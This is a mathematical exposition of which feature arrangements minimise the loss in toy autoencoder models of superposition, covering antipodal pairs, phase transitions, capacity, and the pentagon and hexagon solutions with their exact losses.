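# Loss-optimal feature geometry in toy models of superposition

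## The toy model and what counts as an optimal arrangement

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of m numbers, or equivalently a point in m-dimensional space. Researchers who study the insides of these networks often assume that each property a network tracks, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve, corresponds to a direction in that space. They call these properties features. The space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, and there are probably far more than m features worth storing. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Some directions then have to overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up a false signal, called interference, from the others.

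This is hard to study in language models because nobody has a list of their true features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a report from the AI company Anthropic, therefore uses a small model whose features the experimenter chooses. The model is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. After training, the feature directions often formed regular shapes. Which shapes are optimal depends on the exact form of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

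### The data, the map and the loss

An input is a vector x with n independent entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it has mean p/2 and variance p/3 − p²/4. We call p the activation probability, and a small p means sparse features. The 2022 report uses S = 1 − p instead. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice, and Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, draw values between 0 and 2.

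The model has a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, and a bias vector b with n entries:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column W_i is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's value. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading out. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the rest alone. The loss is the expected squared error, with a weight I_i, the importance of feature i, on each term:

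$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Nearly everything about the geometry sits in the n-by-n matrix WᵀW, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product W_i · W_j. Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|W_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. To copy every input perfectly, the model would need WᵀW to be the identity matrix. This is impossible because WᵀW has rank at most m and the identity has rank n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes WᵀW as a low-rank approximation to the identity, with b offsetting the noise the approximation introduces.

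The bias has two different uses. For a feature that the model does not store (W_i = 0), the best constant guess is the mean, so b_i = p/2. For a stored feature, a negative bias can remove small positive interference. Suppose two features have unit vectors with a dot product of 0.1. When one feature is on at full strength and the other is off, the model outputs 0.1 for the second feature if there is no bias. A bias of −0.1 followed by the ReLU reduces this output to 0, but it also reduces a true value of 0.5 to 0.4 and any true value below 0.1 to 0.

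Rotating or reflecting all the feature vectors together does not change the reconstruction. If O is the matrix of the rotation or reflection, then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW, and the reconstruction depends on W only through that product. The best arrangement is therefore a family of weight matrices that differ by a rotation or reflection. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this symmetry, and the freedom to relabel equally important features, to describe an arrangement purely by lengths, angles and biases.

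### Without the ReLU, overlap never pays

Remove the ReLU and the problem becomes a classical one. In a linear autoencoder, choosing the best bias amounts to subtracting the mean from the data, a fact that Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, derive. With the means gone and the features independent, the cross terms in the squared error average to zero, and what remains is

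$$L = v\left[\sum_i I_i\,(1-|W_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_i\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2\right], \qquad v = \frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Elhage and colleagues derive the same two terms by adapting earlier work on linear networks. The first, which they call "feature benefit," shrinks as a feature's vector approaches length 1. The second adds the square of each overlap between features, so positive and negative overlaps count equally. Sparsity enters only through the factor v that multiplies both terms, so it cannot change which arrangement is best.

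Two equally important features in one dimension show how the terms trade off. Here W is a pair of numbers (w₁, w₂), and with both importances equal to 1 the bracket simplifies to 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)². Storing only the first feature, (1, 0), gives the minimum value of 1. Storing both at reduced length, with w₁² = w₂² = ½, also gives 1. Storing both at full length in opposite directions, (1, −1), gives 2, the same as storing nothing. In the linear model, overlap can therefore match the loss from leaving a feature out, but cannot lower it.

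The general case follows from Eckart and Young's 1936 theorem that the closest rank-m approximation to a matrix keeps its m largest singular values and discards the rest. Kunin and colleagues use the same theorem for linear autoencoders. Here the matrix to approximate is diagonal, with the square roots of the importances as its entries. The best WᵀW is therefore the identity on the m most important features and zero everywhere else, and the remaining loss is v times the total importance of the features left out. This orthogonal choice is the only optimum if the last feature kept is more important than the first one dropped. If all importances are equal, many choices tie, including some with overlaps.

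Using the same matrix to write features in and read them out is a restriction, but it isn't the main obstacle. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that when features are equally important, no linear readout, even one with its own weights, gets the bracket below n − m. For an antipodal pair, two features stored in opposite directions, they calculate that the best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

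The training results matched the algebra. With n = 20, m = 5 and importances falling as 0.7^i, Elhage and colleagues found that the linear model stored the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen, which carry about 17% of the total importance. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active, but it began to store more than five as the features became sparser.

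The antipodal pair shows why. If only the first feature is on, with value x, the two readouts before the ReLU are x and −x. The −x adds to the linear model's loss, but the ReLU turns it into 0, which makes the reconstruction perfect. Negative overlap therefore adds no loss as long as only one feature is active at a time. When both are active, their contributions partly or wholly cancel in h, and the model makes errors that no choice of bias can fix. Whether the pair beats a dedicated dimension thus depends on how often both features are active, which depends on p.

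### Capacity

To compare arrangements it helps to have a number for how much room each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues introduced one under the name feature dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, renamed it capacity, which is the term used here:

$$C_i = \frac{|W_i|^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes j = i, so C_i never exceeds 1. If W_i is zero the formula is undefined, and Scherlis and colleagues set C_i = 0. Three cases, all with vectors of length 1:

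- For a dedicated dimension, every other dot product is zero and C_i = 1/1 = 1.
- In an antipodal pair the partner contributes (−1)² = 1, so C_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In an equilateral triangle the vectors stand 120° apart, each dot product is −1/2, and C_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Scherlis and colleagues also give a statistical interpretation of C_i in an appendix. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, C_i is the squared correlation between x_i and its linear readout, the i-th entry of WᵀWx. In the triangle, two thirds of the variance of each readout comes from its own feature, and the other third is interference.

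Two antipodal features on a line have a total capacity of 1, and three features arranged in a triangle in a plane have a total of 2. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed m. Row i of WᵀW is a vector in n dimensions, and C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between that row and the i-th coordinate axis. All the rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. C_i is therefore at most the squared cosine of the angle between axis i and the nearest direction in that subspace, and these maximum values add up to the subspace's dimension. This limits total capacity, and one can then solve for how minimizing a loss divides it among unequal features.

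Capacity describes an arrangement but does not measure how good it is. Because it squares the dot products, two features pointing the same way get 1/2 each, just as in an antipodal pair, although the ReLU can separate only the antipodal pair. It also ignores overall scale, so halving every vector changes the loss but not the capacities. And m dedicated features have the same total capacity as 2m features in antipodal pairs.

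### Four things that pass for "the solution"

The strongest claim about an arrangement is that it is the global minimum, meaning that its weights and biases give the lowest possible expected loss. Proving this requires an argument that covers every possible W and b. The Eckart–Young theorem provides one for the linear model. With the ReLU, the loss is piecewise. In the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the one-active limit, where inputs are so sparse that each has a single nonzero feature, different expressions apply depending on which overlaps the biases cancel. Scherlis and colleagues solve for an optimum, but their model uses squared activations and a different task, so their result concerns the global minimum of a different loss.

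A critical point is any point where the slope of the loss is zero. For a smooth loss, this includes the global minimum but also many worse points. The toy model, for example, has a critical point where it stores nothing, with W = 0 and every bias at the mean. In the linear case, one can count the critical points. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) describes a network with 16 inputs and 4 hidden units that has one minimum and 2,516 saddles, which are critical points from which the loss still falls in some direction. The total of 2,517 is the number of ways to choose at most four of the sixteen principal directions, if weights that differ only by a change of hidden coordinates count as one point.

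For the ReLU model with two dimensions in the one-active limit, Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has zero slope. With six features, a hexagon and a pentagon that leaves one feature out are both critical points, but the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and the pentagon 0.0687. The pentagon is therefore not a global minimum. The proof that the hexagon is critical does not by itself rule out an arrangement with lower loss. Some proofs about the one-active limit cover all weights, while others cover only the slope at one arrangement.

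"Optimal" can also mean the best of a few hand-picked candidates. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues computed exact losses for W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] and marked which was lowest at each sparsity and relative importance. For three features in two dimensions, they compared four options and left out the one in which all three features overlap. These calculations are exact for the candidates but don't cover other arrangements. In a comment published with the report, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the whole loss surface for two features in one dimension, without biases, and found a minimum that wasn't on the list. When features are dense and both matter, the two weights can settle near 1/√2 with the same sign. Guo and colleagues apply the same approach to thousands of features, with a wider set of candidates. They assume that some features share one common length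 while the rest have length zero, approximate the interference by random noise, and minimise the loss within that form.

The arrangement that training finds is a fourth matter, because it depends on where the weights start and how they move. McGrath noted that the global minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting points that lead to it) than a worse local one. Elhage and colleagues worked around such failures by training repeatedly. For the two-feature diagram they trained ten models per setting, discarded the worst and averaged the others, while for pentagons in the plane they kept only the lowest-loss fit. The second method favours the optimum much more strongly. Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the pentagon to the better hexagon. Even for the linear model, Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large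 linear autoencoders*, find limits of large size in which the starting weights keep training trapped away from the known optimum.

The shapes seen in trained toy models are first of all evidence about which arrangements training reaches. A trained model with a lower loss than a supposed optimum refutes it, but a thousand runs that end in the same shape don't prove that the shape is the global minimum, because they may share a wide basin. Geometry measured in a language model is even less direct evidence, because a language model minimises its error in predicting text, and its features, their importances and their activation probabilities all have to be estimated.

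## Exact losses for two features in one dimension and three in two

With two features and one dimension, the toy model's loss can be calculated by hand. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Active values are uniform between 0 and 1, as before.

### Dropping a feature or sharing the line

Suppose the model stores only the first feature, with W = (1, 0). It then reproduces that feature perfectly. For the second it outputs the mean, p/2, and the expected squared error is the feature's variance:

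$$L_{\text{drop}} = I\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

The alternative is the antipodal pair, W = (1, −1), with both biases at zero. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active with values 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3. In general both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two independent uniform values exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t) and its mean square is

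$$\int_0^1 2t^2(1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{6}$$

Both features are active with probability p², which gives

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{p^2(1+I)}{6}$$

When I is at most 1, the pair has the lower loss if p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). When I is greater than 1, the first feature is the better one to drop, and the threshold becomes 4/(5 + 2I). Both formulas give 4/7, or about 0.57, when the features are equally important. When one feature is ten times as important as the other, the threshold is only 0.16.

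These numbers depend on the distribution of values and on what the model outputs for a dropped feature. Shi and colleagues work the same example with on/off features, whose value is always 1 when active. Their pair has a loss of 2p², while dropping a feature and outputting 0 has a loss of p, so the pair has the lower loss when p is below 1/2. They point out that outputting the mean would be better. Doing so lowers the loss from dropping a feature to p − p² and the threshold to 1/3. The choice between 0 and the mean matters even more with uniform values. If the model outputs 0 for a dropped feature of equal importance, the pair has the lower loss at every p below 1.

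The two formulas are exact for the stated weights and biases, but those settings aren't quite optimal. When both features are active, the pair's outputs are too low, so a small positive bias lowers the loss. For equally important features with unit vectors, choosing the best bias moves the threshold from 0.57 to about 0.63. For rare features, the best bias is only about p²/6 and lowers the loss by an amount of order p⁴.

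### Why the switch is abrupt

Each formula is a smooth function of p. At equal importance the two curves cross at p = 4/7, where both equal 16/147, or about 0.109. As p rises through the crossing, the lower loss switches from the pair's curve to the other one. The lower loss changes continuously, but its slope drops from 8/21 (about 0.38) to 1/21 (about 0.05), and the second feature's weight jumps from −1 to 0. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order phase transition.

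Where the losses of two candidates cross, the weights have to jump only if the weights in between have a higher loss. One can test this by starting from the dropped arrangement and giving the second feature a small weight −t. The first feature's output is then too low by about tx₂ whenever both features are active, which adds t²p²/3 to the loss. The second feature's error, once its bias is reset, falls by I t²(p/3 − p²/4).

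Take I = 0.1, where the curves cross at p = 0.16. The added loss there is 0.0085t² and the saving is 0.0047t², so a small weight makes the model worse even though a large one brings it back level. Re-tuning the first feature's length and bias does not reverse this. The two arrangements sit in separate valleys of the loss, and the optimum jumps from one to the other. (The valley around the pair has its lowest point at a second weight nearer −0.8 than −1, because shortening the less important feature protects the more important one. This lowers the pair's loss by about 5%.)

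The barrier disappears near equal importance. At I = 1, the added loss equals the saving exactly at p = 4/7, so at that p the weights can move between the two arrangements without raising the loss.

### The 2022 phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues plotted this choice as a phase diagram, which maps the arrangement with the lowest loss under each set of conditions. The axes were the second feature's importance, from 0.1 to 10, and the activation probability, from 1 down to 0.01. The theoretical version compares the exact losses of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the trained version averages the best nine of ten models at each point. They coloured each point by the length of the second feature's vector and by how strongly the first feature's vector projects onto its direction.

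Both versions had the same three regions. The model stored only the first feature when the second was unimportant, only the second when it was much more important than the first, and both as a pair when the second's importance was in between and the features were rare enough. The boundaries looked sharp, and for the theoretical version the team confirmed from the crossing loss curves that the transition is first-order. They used "phase change" loosely to mean a discontinuous change, whereas in physics the term usually refers to a limit of infinite system size.

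The trained diagram was blurry around the triple point, where the three regions meet. McGrath solved the model without biases, found that the minimum moves smoothly through weight space in part of this area, and attributed the blur to this movement. The vanishing barrier at I = 1 suggests the same explanation for the model with biases.

At McGrath's extra minimum, both weights are near 1/√2. Because both are positive, the ReLU's input is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the model outputs the average of x₁ and x₂ for both features. At equal importance, cases with exactly one active feature contribute p(1 − p)/3 to the expected loss and cases with two contribute p²/12, for a total of p/3 − p²/4. This equals the loss from dropping a feature and outputting its mean, which a model without biases cannot do because it cannot output a constant. Averaging therefore has a lower loss than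 the unit-length pair above the same threshold, p = 4/7. McGrath found that the transition between the two appears to be discontinuous.

The diagrams have been replicated, though they depend to some extent on the set-up. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced them for Elhage and colleagues in 2022 and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) used the same two axes for larger toy models. With two hidden dimensions, the ordinary model again ignored the last feature when it was relatively unimportant and not very sparse. After training, paired directions can be almost exactly opposite. Two pairs in a toy model examined in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) had cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999.

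A penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, shrinks the region where the pair has the lowest loss. A blog post, *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss of the model without biases. This adds 2λ to the loss for the pair and λ for a single stored feature. At equal importance, with the loss as defined here, the pair then has a lower loss than a single feature only if p(1 − p)/3 is greater than λ, which is impossible if λ exceeds 1/12. For any fixed penalty, the pair also has a higher loss than a single feature when features are very rare, because its advantage shrinks with p while the penalty does not. Very rare features are not worth storing, and in the post's trained models both weights were zero when sparsity and the penalty were high. The post's theoretical and trained diagrams were similar but did not match exactly.

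### Three features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues then asked the same question about three features in two dimensions. Two features have importance 1 and the third, which they call the "extra feature", has importance I. They described each candidate by the one direction in feature space that W sends to zero. If W ignores (0, 1, 1), for example, then W₂ + W₃ = 0 and the second and third features form an antipodal pair. With unit vectors, zero biases for stored features and the mean as the output for dropped ones, the four candidates have these losses:

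| Arrangement | Ignored direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extra feature dropped | (0, 0, 1) | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| One of the other two dropped | (1, 0, 0) | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Extra feature paired with another | (0, 1, 1) | p²(1 + I)/6 |
| Other two paired, extra feature alone | (1, 1, 0) | p²/3 |

For I below 1, either the first or the third row is best, so the boundary is the same curve as before, p = 4I/(2 + 5I). For I above 1, the extra feature always gets its own dimension. The other two share a dimension if p is below 4/7, and otherwise one of them is not represented. A rare extra feature therefore goes from sharing a dimension to having its own as its importance passes 1.

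The analysis left out the fifth natural option, in which W ignores (1, 1, 1) and the three vectors form an equilateral triangle. The calculation shows that this triangle is not optimal for values uniform between 0 and 1, although Elhage and colleagues wrote elsewhere in the report that it would not be surprising if it were optimal when all three features are equally important and equally sparse.

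Take equal importances, unit vectors and zero biases. Each dot product in the triangle is −1/2. A single active feature causes no error, because the ReLU removes the negative readouts of the other two. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the first output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2), so its error is x₂/2 or x₁, whichever is smaller. The mean square of that error is 1/16. There are two such errors for each pair of active features and three possible pairs, which gives 6/16, or 3/8. When all three features are active, the three squared errors add up to 1/2 on average. The exact loss is therefore

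$$L_{\text{triangle}} = 3p^2(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{8}+\frac{p^3}{2} = \frac{3p^2}{8}+\frac{p^3}{8}$$

An antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension has a loss of p²/3, which is lower than the triangle's at every p. Yet the triangle has less overlap, since its squared dot products add up to 3/2, counting each pair of features in both orders, compared with 2 for the arrangement with the antipodal pair. By the general bound that Shi and colleagues review, 3/2 is the lowest possible total for three unit vectors in a plane.

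The pair wins because the ReLU limits how much harm an overlap can do. Suppose two features have a dot product of −c, with c between 0 and 1. When both are active, the interference pushes the first output down by cx₂, but the output can't go below zero, so the error can't exceed x₁ itself. The mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(x_1, c\,x_2)^2\big] = \frac{c^2}{3}-\frac{c^3}{6}$$

The first term is the error without a limit, and the second is the reduction due to the limit. The limit reduces the error by a quarter for c = 1/2 and by half for c = 1, so one large overlap adds less loss than three moderate ones. Without the limit, the loss from two features being active at a time would be p²/2 for the triangle and 2p²/3 for the pair, and the triangle would have the lower total loss for small p.

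For rare features this result extends to all possible weights and biases. Elhage and colleagues group the loss by the number of active features. When p is small, the one-feature terms are proportional to p and the two-feature terms to p². To match a loss of p²/3, an arrangement must therefore reproduce single active features almost perfectly. As p approaches zero, this forces unit vectors, zero biases and no positive dot products. Write the three dot products as −c₁, −c₂ and −c₃. The p² part of the loss is then p² times

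$$\frac{2}{3}\left(c_1^2+c_2^2+c_3^2\right)-\frac{1}{3}\left(c_1^3+c_2^3+c_3^3\right)$$

In a plane, these three numbers are the cosines of the angles of a triangle with no obtuse angle, including the flat limiting case with angles of 0°, 90° and 90°. Their squares add up to 1 − 2c₁c₂c₃, so the expression is at least 1/3 provided that

$$c_1^2(1-c_1)+c_2^2(1-c_2)+c_3^2(1-c_3)\ \ge\ 2c_1c_2c_3$$

This inequality always holds. Trigonometry gives 1 − c₁ ≥ 2c₂c₃, and likewise for the other two cosines, so the left side is at least 2c₁c₂c₃(c₁ + c₂ + c₃), and the three cosines sum to at least 1. Equality requires one cosine to be 1 and the others 0, which is the antipodal pair with a dedicated dimension. This arrangement is therefore the global minimum for three equally important features in the limit of small p. When features are common, the argument no longer applies because the best lengths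 and biases differ noticeably from 1 and 0.

Omitting the triangle did not distort the 2022 diagram for rare features, even when their importances are unequal. With importances 1, 1 and I, the triangle has a loss of about p²(2 + I)/8. This is always higher than the loss of the better of the two pair arrangements, and the gap is smallest at I = 1.

With on/off features, an active feature always has value 1, so a dot product of −c lowers its output by exactly c and the limit does not reduce the loss. With unit vectors and zero biases, the triangle's loss is 3p²/2 + 3p³/2 and the pair's is 2p², so the triangle has the lower loss when p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues note that the triangle's three vectors cancel when all three features are on, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. It is reasonable to expect three equal features to form a triangle if they are on/off, but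 not if they take the uniform values of the 2022 experiments.

### One more feature than there are dimensions

The two-feature comparison also settles a question about models of any size: whether storing m features at right angles and dropping the rest can be optimal. Guo and colleagues show that it can't be when features are independent, equally important and rare. They start from m orthogonal features and add one more, pointing in the direction opposite to one of the stored ones. All the other features stay orthogonal to this pair, so their reconstructions do not change. In the present notation, the model saves p/3 − p²/4 by no longer dropping the new feature, and it pays p²/3 for inputs on which both members of the pair are active. At p = 0.1 it saves 0.031 and pays 0.003. (Their values run from 0 to 2, which multiplies both amounts by four and leaves the comparison unchanged.)

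The argument holds for any distribution of feature values with finite variance, not only the uniform one. Representing the extra feature removes loss of order p and adds loss of order p², so it reduces the total loss once p is small enough. The assumption that features are independent matters more. Guo and colleagues write the added loss in terms of the probability that both features are active together, and two features that always appear together would make a bad pair.

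The same step applies to each dimension. With equally important features and p below 4/7, m antipodal pairs represent 2m features and have a lower loss than any m features at right angles. This rules out orthogonal storage as the optimum but does not identify the best overlapping arrangement. The argument also covers at most 2m features, because 2m is the largest number of unit vectors that fit in m dimensions without a positive dot product. With five or more features in a plane, some interference must be positive, and a ReLU with zero bias does not remove it even when only one feature is active.

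## The best arrangements when only one feature is active at a time

When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one. The loss on these inputs largely determines which arrangement is best, and this loss has an exact formula even when some overlaps must be positive. All importances equal 1 in this section unless stated otherwise.

### Expanding the loss by the number of active features

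The probability that a given set of k features is active, with every other feature off, is p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). Elhage and colleagues used this in 2022 to split the expected loss into one term for each number of active features:

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1}L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2}L_2 + \dots + p^n L_n$$

Here L_k is the expected error for a given set of k active features, added up over all such sets.

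L₀ is the error on an empty input, where the hidden vector is zero and the model outputs ReLU(b_i) for feature i. L₀ is therefore the sum of ReLU(b_i)², which penalizes positive biases. For small p its weight in the loss is close to 1, so a dropped feature gets a bias of only p/2, which lowers its loss from p/3 to p/3 − p²/4. This reduction is of order p², so to first order in p all biases can be taken as zero or negative, and the loss is then about pL₁.

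With zero biases, the one-active term is

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sum_i (1-|W_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2\right]$$

The bracketed expression is the same as in the linear model, except for the ReLU in the second sum. That ReLU removes every negative overlap from the loss, as it does for the antipodal pair.

The one-active term can generally be relied on to dominate only if np is small. Inputs with two active features are (n − 1)p/(2(1 − p)) times as common as inputs with one. For six features and p = 0.01, this ratio is about 0.025. For 400 features at the same p, it is about 2, so inputs with a single active feature are no longer typical.

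Orthogonality relaxes this condition. Suppose the features fall into blocks, each occupying a subspace orthogonal to all the other features. The reconstruction of a feature then depends only on the features in its own block, and the total loss is exactly the sum of the losses of smaller toy models, one per block. If 400 features form 200 antipodal pairs, an error requires both features in a pair to be active, so it's enough for p itself to be small. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point in words, noting that trained models often let each feature interfere with only a few others, which makes the one-active term more important relative to the rest.

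### Up to 2m features at no loss

As with three features in a plane, a model can store all n features with no error on one-active inputs only if it has unit vectors, zero biases and no positive dot products between different vectors. The largest possible n is therefore the number of nonzero vectors that can fit in m dimensions with no two having a positive dot product.

The maximum is 2m vectors. One antipodal pair along each of m perpendicular axes reaches it, and Fuglede (2014) proves in *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix* that no family can exceed it. The proof's central step is a projection, which leads to a short induction.

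Take one of the vectors, scale it to length 1 and call it v. Project all the others onto the subspace perpendicular to v. For two of these vectors, u and w, the dot product of the projections is

$$u'\cdot w' = u\cdot w - (u\cdot v)(w\cdot v)$$

Both factors in the last term are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and the projections again have no positive dot product. A projection can be zero only if the original vector points exactly opposite to v. At most one vector does, since two such vectors would point the same way and have a positive dot product. After v and any vector opposite to it are removed, the projections of the remaining vectors form a family of the same kind in m − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step removes at most two vectors per dimension until only a line is left, which can contain at most two, so the total is at most 2m.

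Fuglede also shows that the only families of exactly 2m vectors are m antipodal pairs at right angles to one another. When n = 2m in the one-active problem, this is therefore the only arrangement with zero loss, apart from rotations, reflections and relabelling, and it is optimal because the loss cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2023 to show that the square, which consists of two perpendicular pairs, is a global minimum for four features in a plane.

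With fewer than 2m features, many arrangements have L₁ = 0. Fuglede's decomposition theorem describes them. Every family without positive dot products splits in exactly one way into mutually perpendicular blocks that cannot be split further, and a block that spans r dimensions contains either r or r + 1 vectors. For example, five features in three dimensions could form a triangle and a pair, or two pairs and a dedicated dimension. Both have L₁ = 0, so which is better depends on the loss on inputs with two active features. Since the losses of blocks add, the earlier comparison of three features in a plane applies here, and the two pairs with a dedicated dimension have the lower loss when features are rare.

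### How far the comparison with electric charges holds

In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson asked how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that minimising L₁ becomes a similar problem when all importances are equal, all biases are zero, and a fixed number of features have vectors of length 1 while the rest have length 0. The first sum in L₁ is then constant, and minimising the second means spreading points over a sphere to make a certain energy as low as possible. They called this a generalised Thomson problem with a slightly unusual energy function.

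The best arrangement depends heavily on the energy function. For two charges at an angle θ, the electric energy is proportional to 1/(2 sin(θ/2)), which grows without limit as the charges meet and falls until they are opposite each other. The toy model's energy is proportional to cos²θ up to 90° and zero beyond that, so features more than 90° apart do not repel. This is why the tied arrangements above exist. Three charges on a circle always form an equilateral triangle, whereas three equally important and rare features in a plane form a pair plus a feature with its own dimension.

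The toy energy is also finite at short range. Two unit vectors that point the same way add 2 to the bracket in L₁, while dropping one of them adds only 1. The model can therefore drop a point when the sphere becomes crowded, whereas the number of charges in Thomson's problem is fixed.

A related problem, named after the botanist Tammes, is to place points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, mentions both problems and suggests that neural networks may naturally approximate their solutions.

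The analogy also fixes the lengths and biases, and with more than 2m features the best model changes both.

### Negative biases and longer vectors

With more than 2m stored features, at least one overlap must be positive. Suppose W_i · W_j = d, with d positive, and only feature j is on, with value x. The readout of feature i before the ReLU is then dx + b. Write the bias as b = −β. The model outputs zero as long as x is below β/d, and above that it outputs dx − β. For β between 0 and d, the expected squared error is

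$$\int_{\beta/d}^{1}(dx-\beta)^2\,dx = \frac{(d-\beta)^3}{3d}$$

Without the bias the error is d²/3. A bias of half the overlap, β = d/2, reduces it to an eighth of that.

The same bias distorts the feature's own value, x. With a = |W_i|², the readout is zero when x is below β/a and ax − β otherwise. A longer vector raises a, which corrects the error on average but not for each value, because multiplying x cannot undo the subtraction of a constant. The output then has a slope greater than 1, so it is too low for weak activations and too high for strong ones.

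Chen and colleagues worked out these integrals for every combination of weights and biases. They write the result as a potential H, which is three times L₁. For a stored feature with a bias between −a and 0, the contribution to H is

$$H_i = (1-a)^2 + 3(1-a)\beta + 3\beta^2 - \frac{\beta^3}{a^2} - \frac{\beta^3}{a} + \sum_{j:\,d_{ij}>\beta}\frac{(d_{ij}-\beta)^3}{d_{ij}}$$

where d_ij is the dot product of W_i and W_j. The last sum is the interference, and everything before it measures the distortion of the feature's own value. A dropped feature with a zero or negative bias contributes exactly 1. In their set-up every input has exactly one active feature, each with probability 1/n, so the average loss is L = H/(3n). In the notation of the full model with small p, the loss is about pH/3. The formula holds for any number of dimensions.

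The trade-off between interference and distortion exists because feature values vary, so it disappears for on/off features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe how a small negative bias removes the false signals from a single active feature, after which multiplying W by √α and b by α restores the active value. If no two of the unit vectors have a dot product above some μ < 1, a bias of −μ and a factor α = 1/(1 − μ) make the output exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for all others. Any number of distinct directions in a plane would therefore give zero loss when only one feature is active. The factor becomes large when directions are close together, which magnifies the errors when two features are active. The theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues concern recovering which features are on, not minimizing squared error. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit for zero loss remains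 2m features.

Trained pentagons have the properties that the formula predicts. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05, where inputs with two active features are about a tenth as common as inputs with one. The vectors formed a regular pentagon but did not lie on the unit circle. The team explained that the biases were slightly negative, which cut off noise, and that the vector lengths had changed to compensate. Chen and colleagues later calculated that the best length in the one-active limit is 1.170 and the best bias is −0.282.

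### Six features in a plane

With six features and two dimensions, the model can store four features as a square, five as a pentagon or all six as a hexagon. In the square, every vector has length 1, and each stored feature has a bias of 0 and contributes nothing to H.

For the hexagon, Chen and colleagues give a length of 1.3205 and a bias of −0.6181. The squared length is a = 1.744. Neighbouring vectors are 60° apart, so their dot product is half of that, d = 0.872. All other overlaps are negative. Each neighbour therefore adds

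$$\frac{(0.872-0.618)^3}{0.872} \approx 0.019$$

and the two neighbours together add 0.037. The distortion terms come to 0.107, for a total of 0.145 per feature. The pentagon's shorter vectors and wider angles give 0.013 for interference and 0.034 for distortion, or 0.047 in total.

The hexagon's readout is crude. Any feature value below 0.35 comes out as zero, and a value of 1 comes out as 1.13. When one feature is fully on, each of its neighbours shows a false signal of 0.25, compared with 0.14 in the pentagon. Without the bias, the hexagon's false signal would be 0.87.

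Adding up the stored and dropped features gives the losses:

| Arrangement | H per stored feature | Total H | Loss, H/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped | 0 | 2 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 0.047 | 1.237 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 0.145 | 0.867 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon has the lowest loss of the three. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon raises the loss on each of the five features already stored by about 0.097, or 0.49 in total, but it lowers the loss on the sixth from 1 to 0.145, a drop of 0.86.

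Biases are essential to this result. The formula for L₁ with zero biases makes it easy to calculate H for the same shapes under tighter restrictions:

| Arrangement | Unit vectors, no biases | Best common length, no biases | Best common length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 2 | 0.87 |

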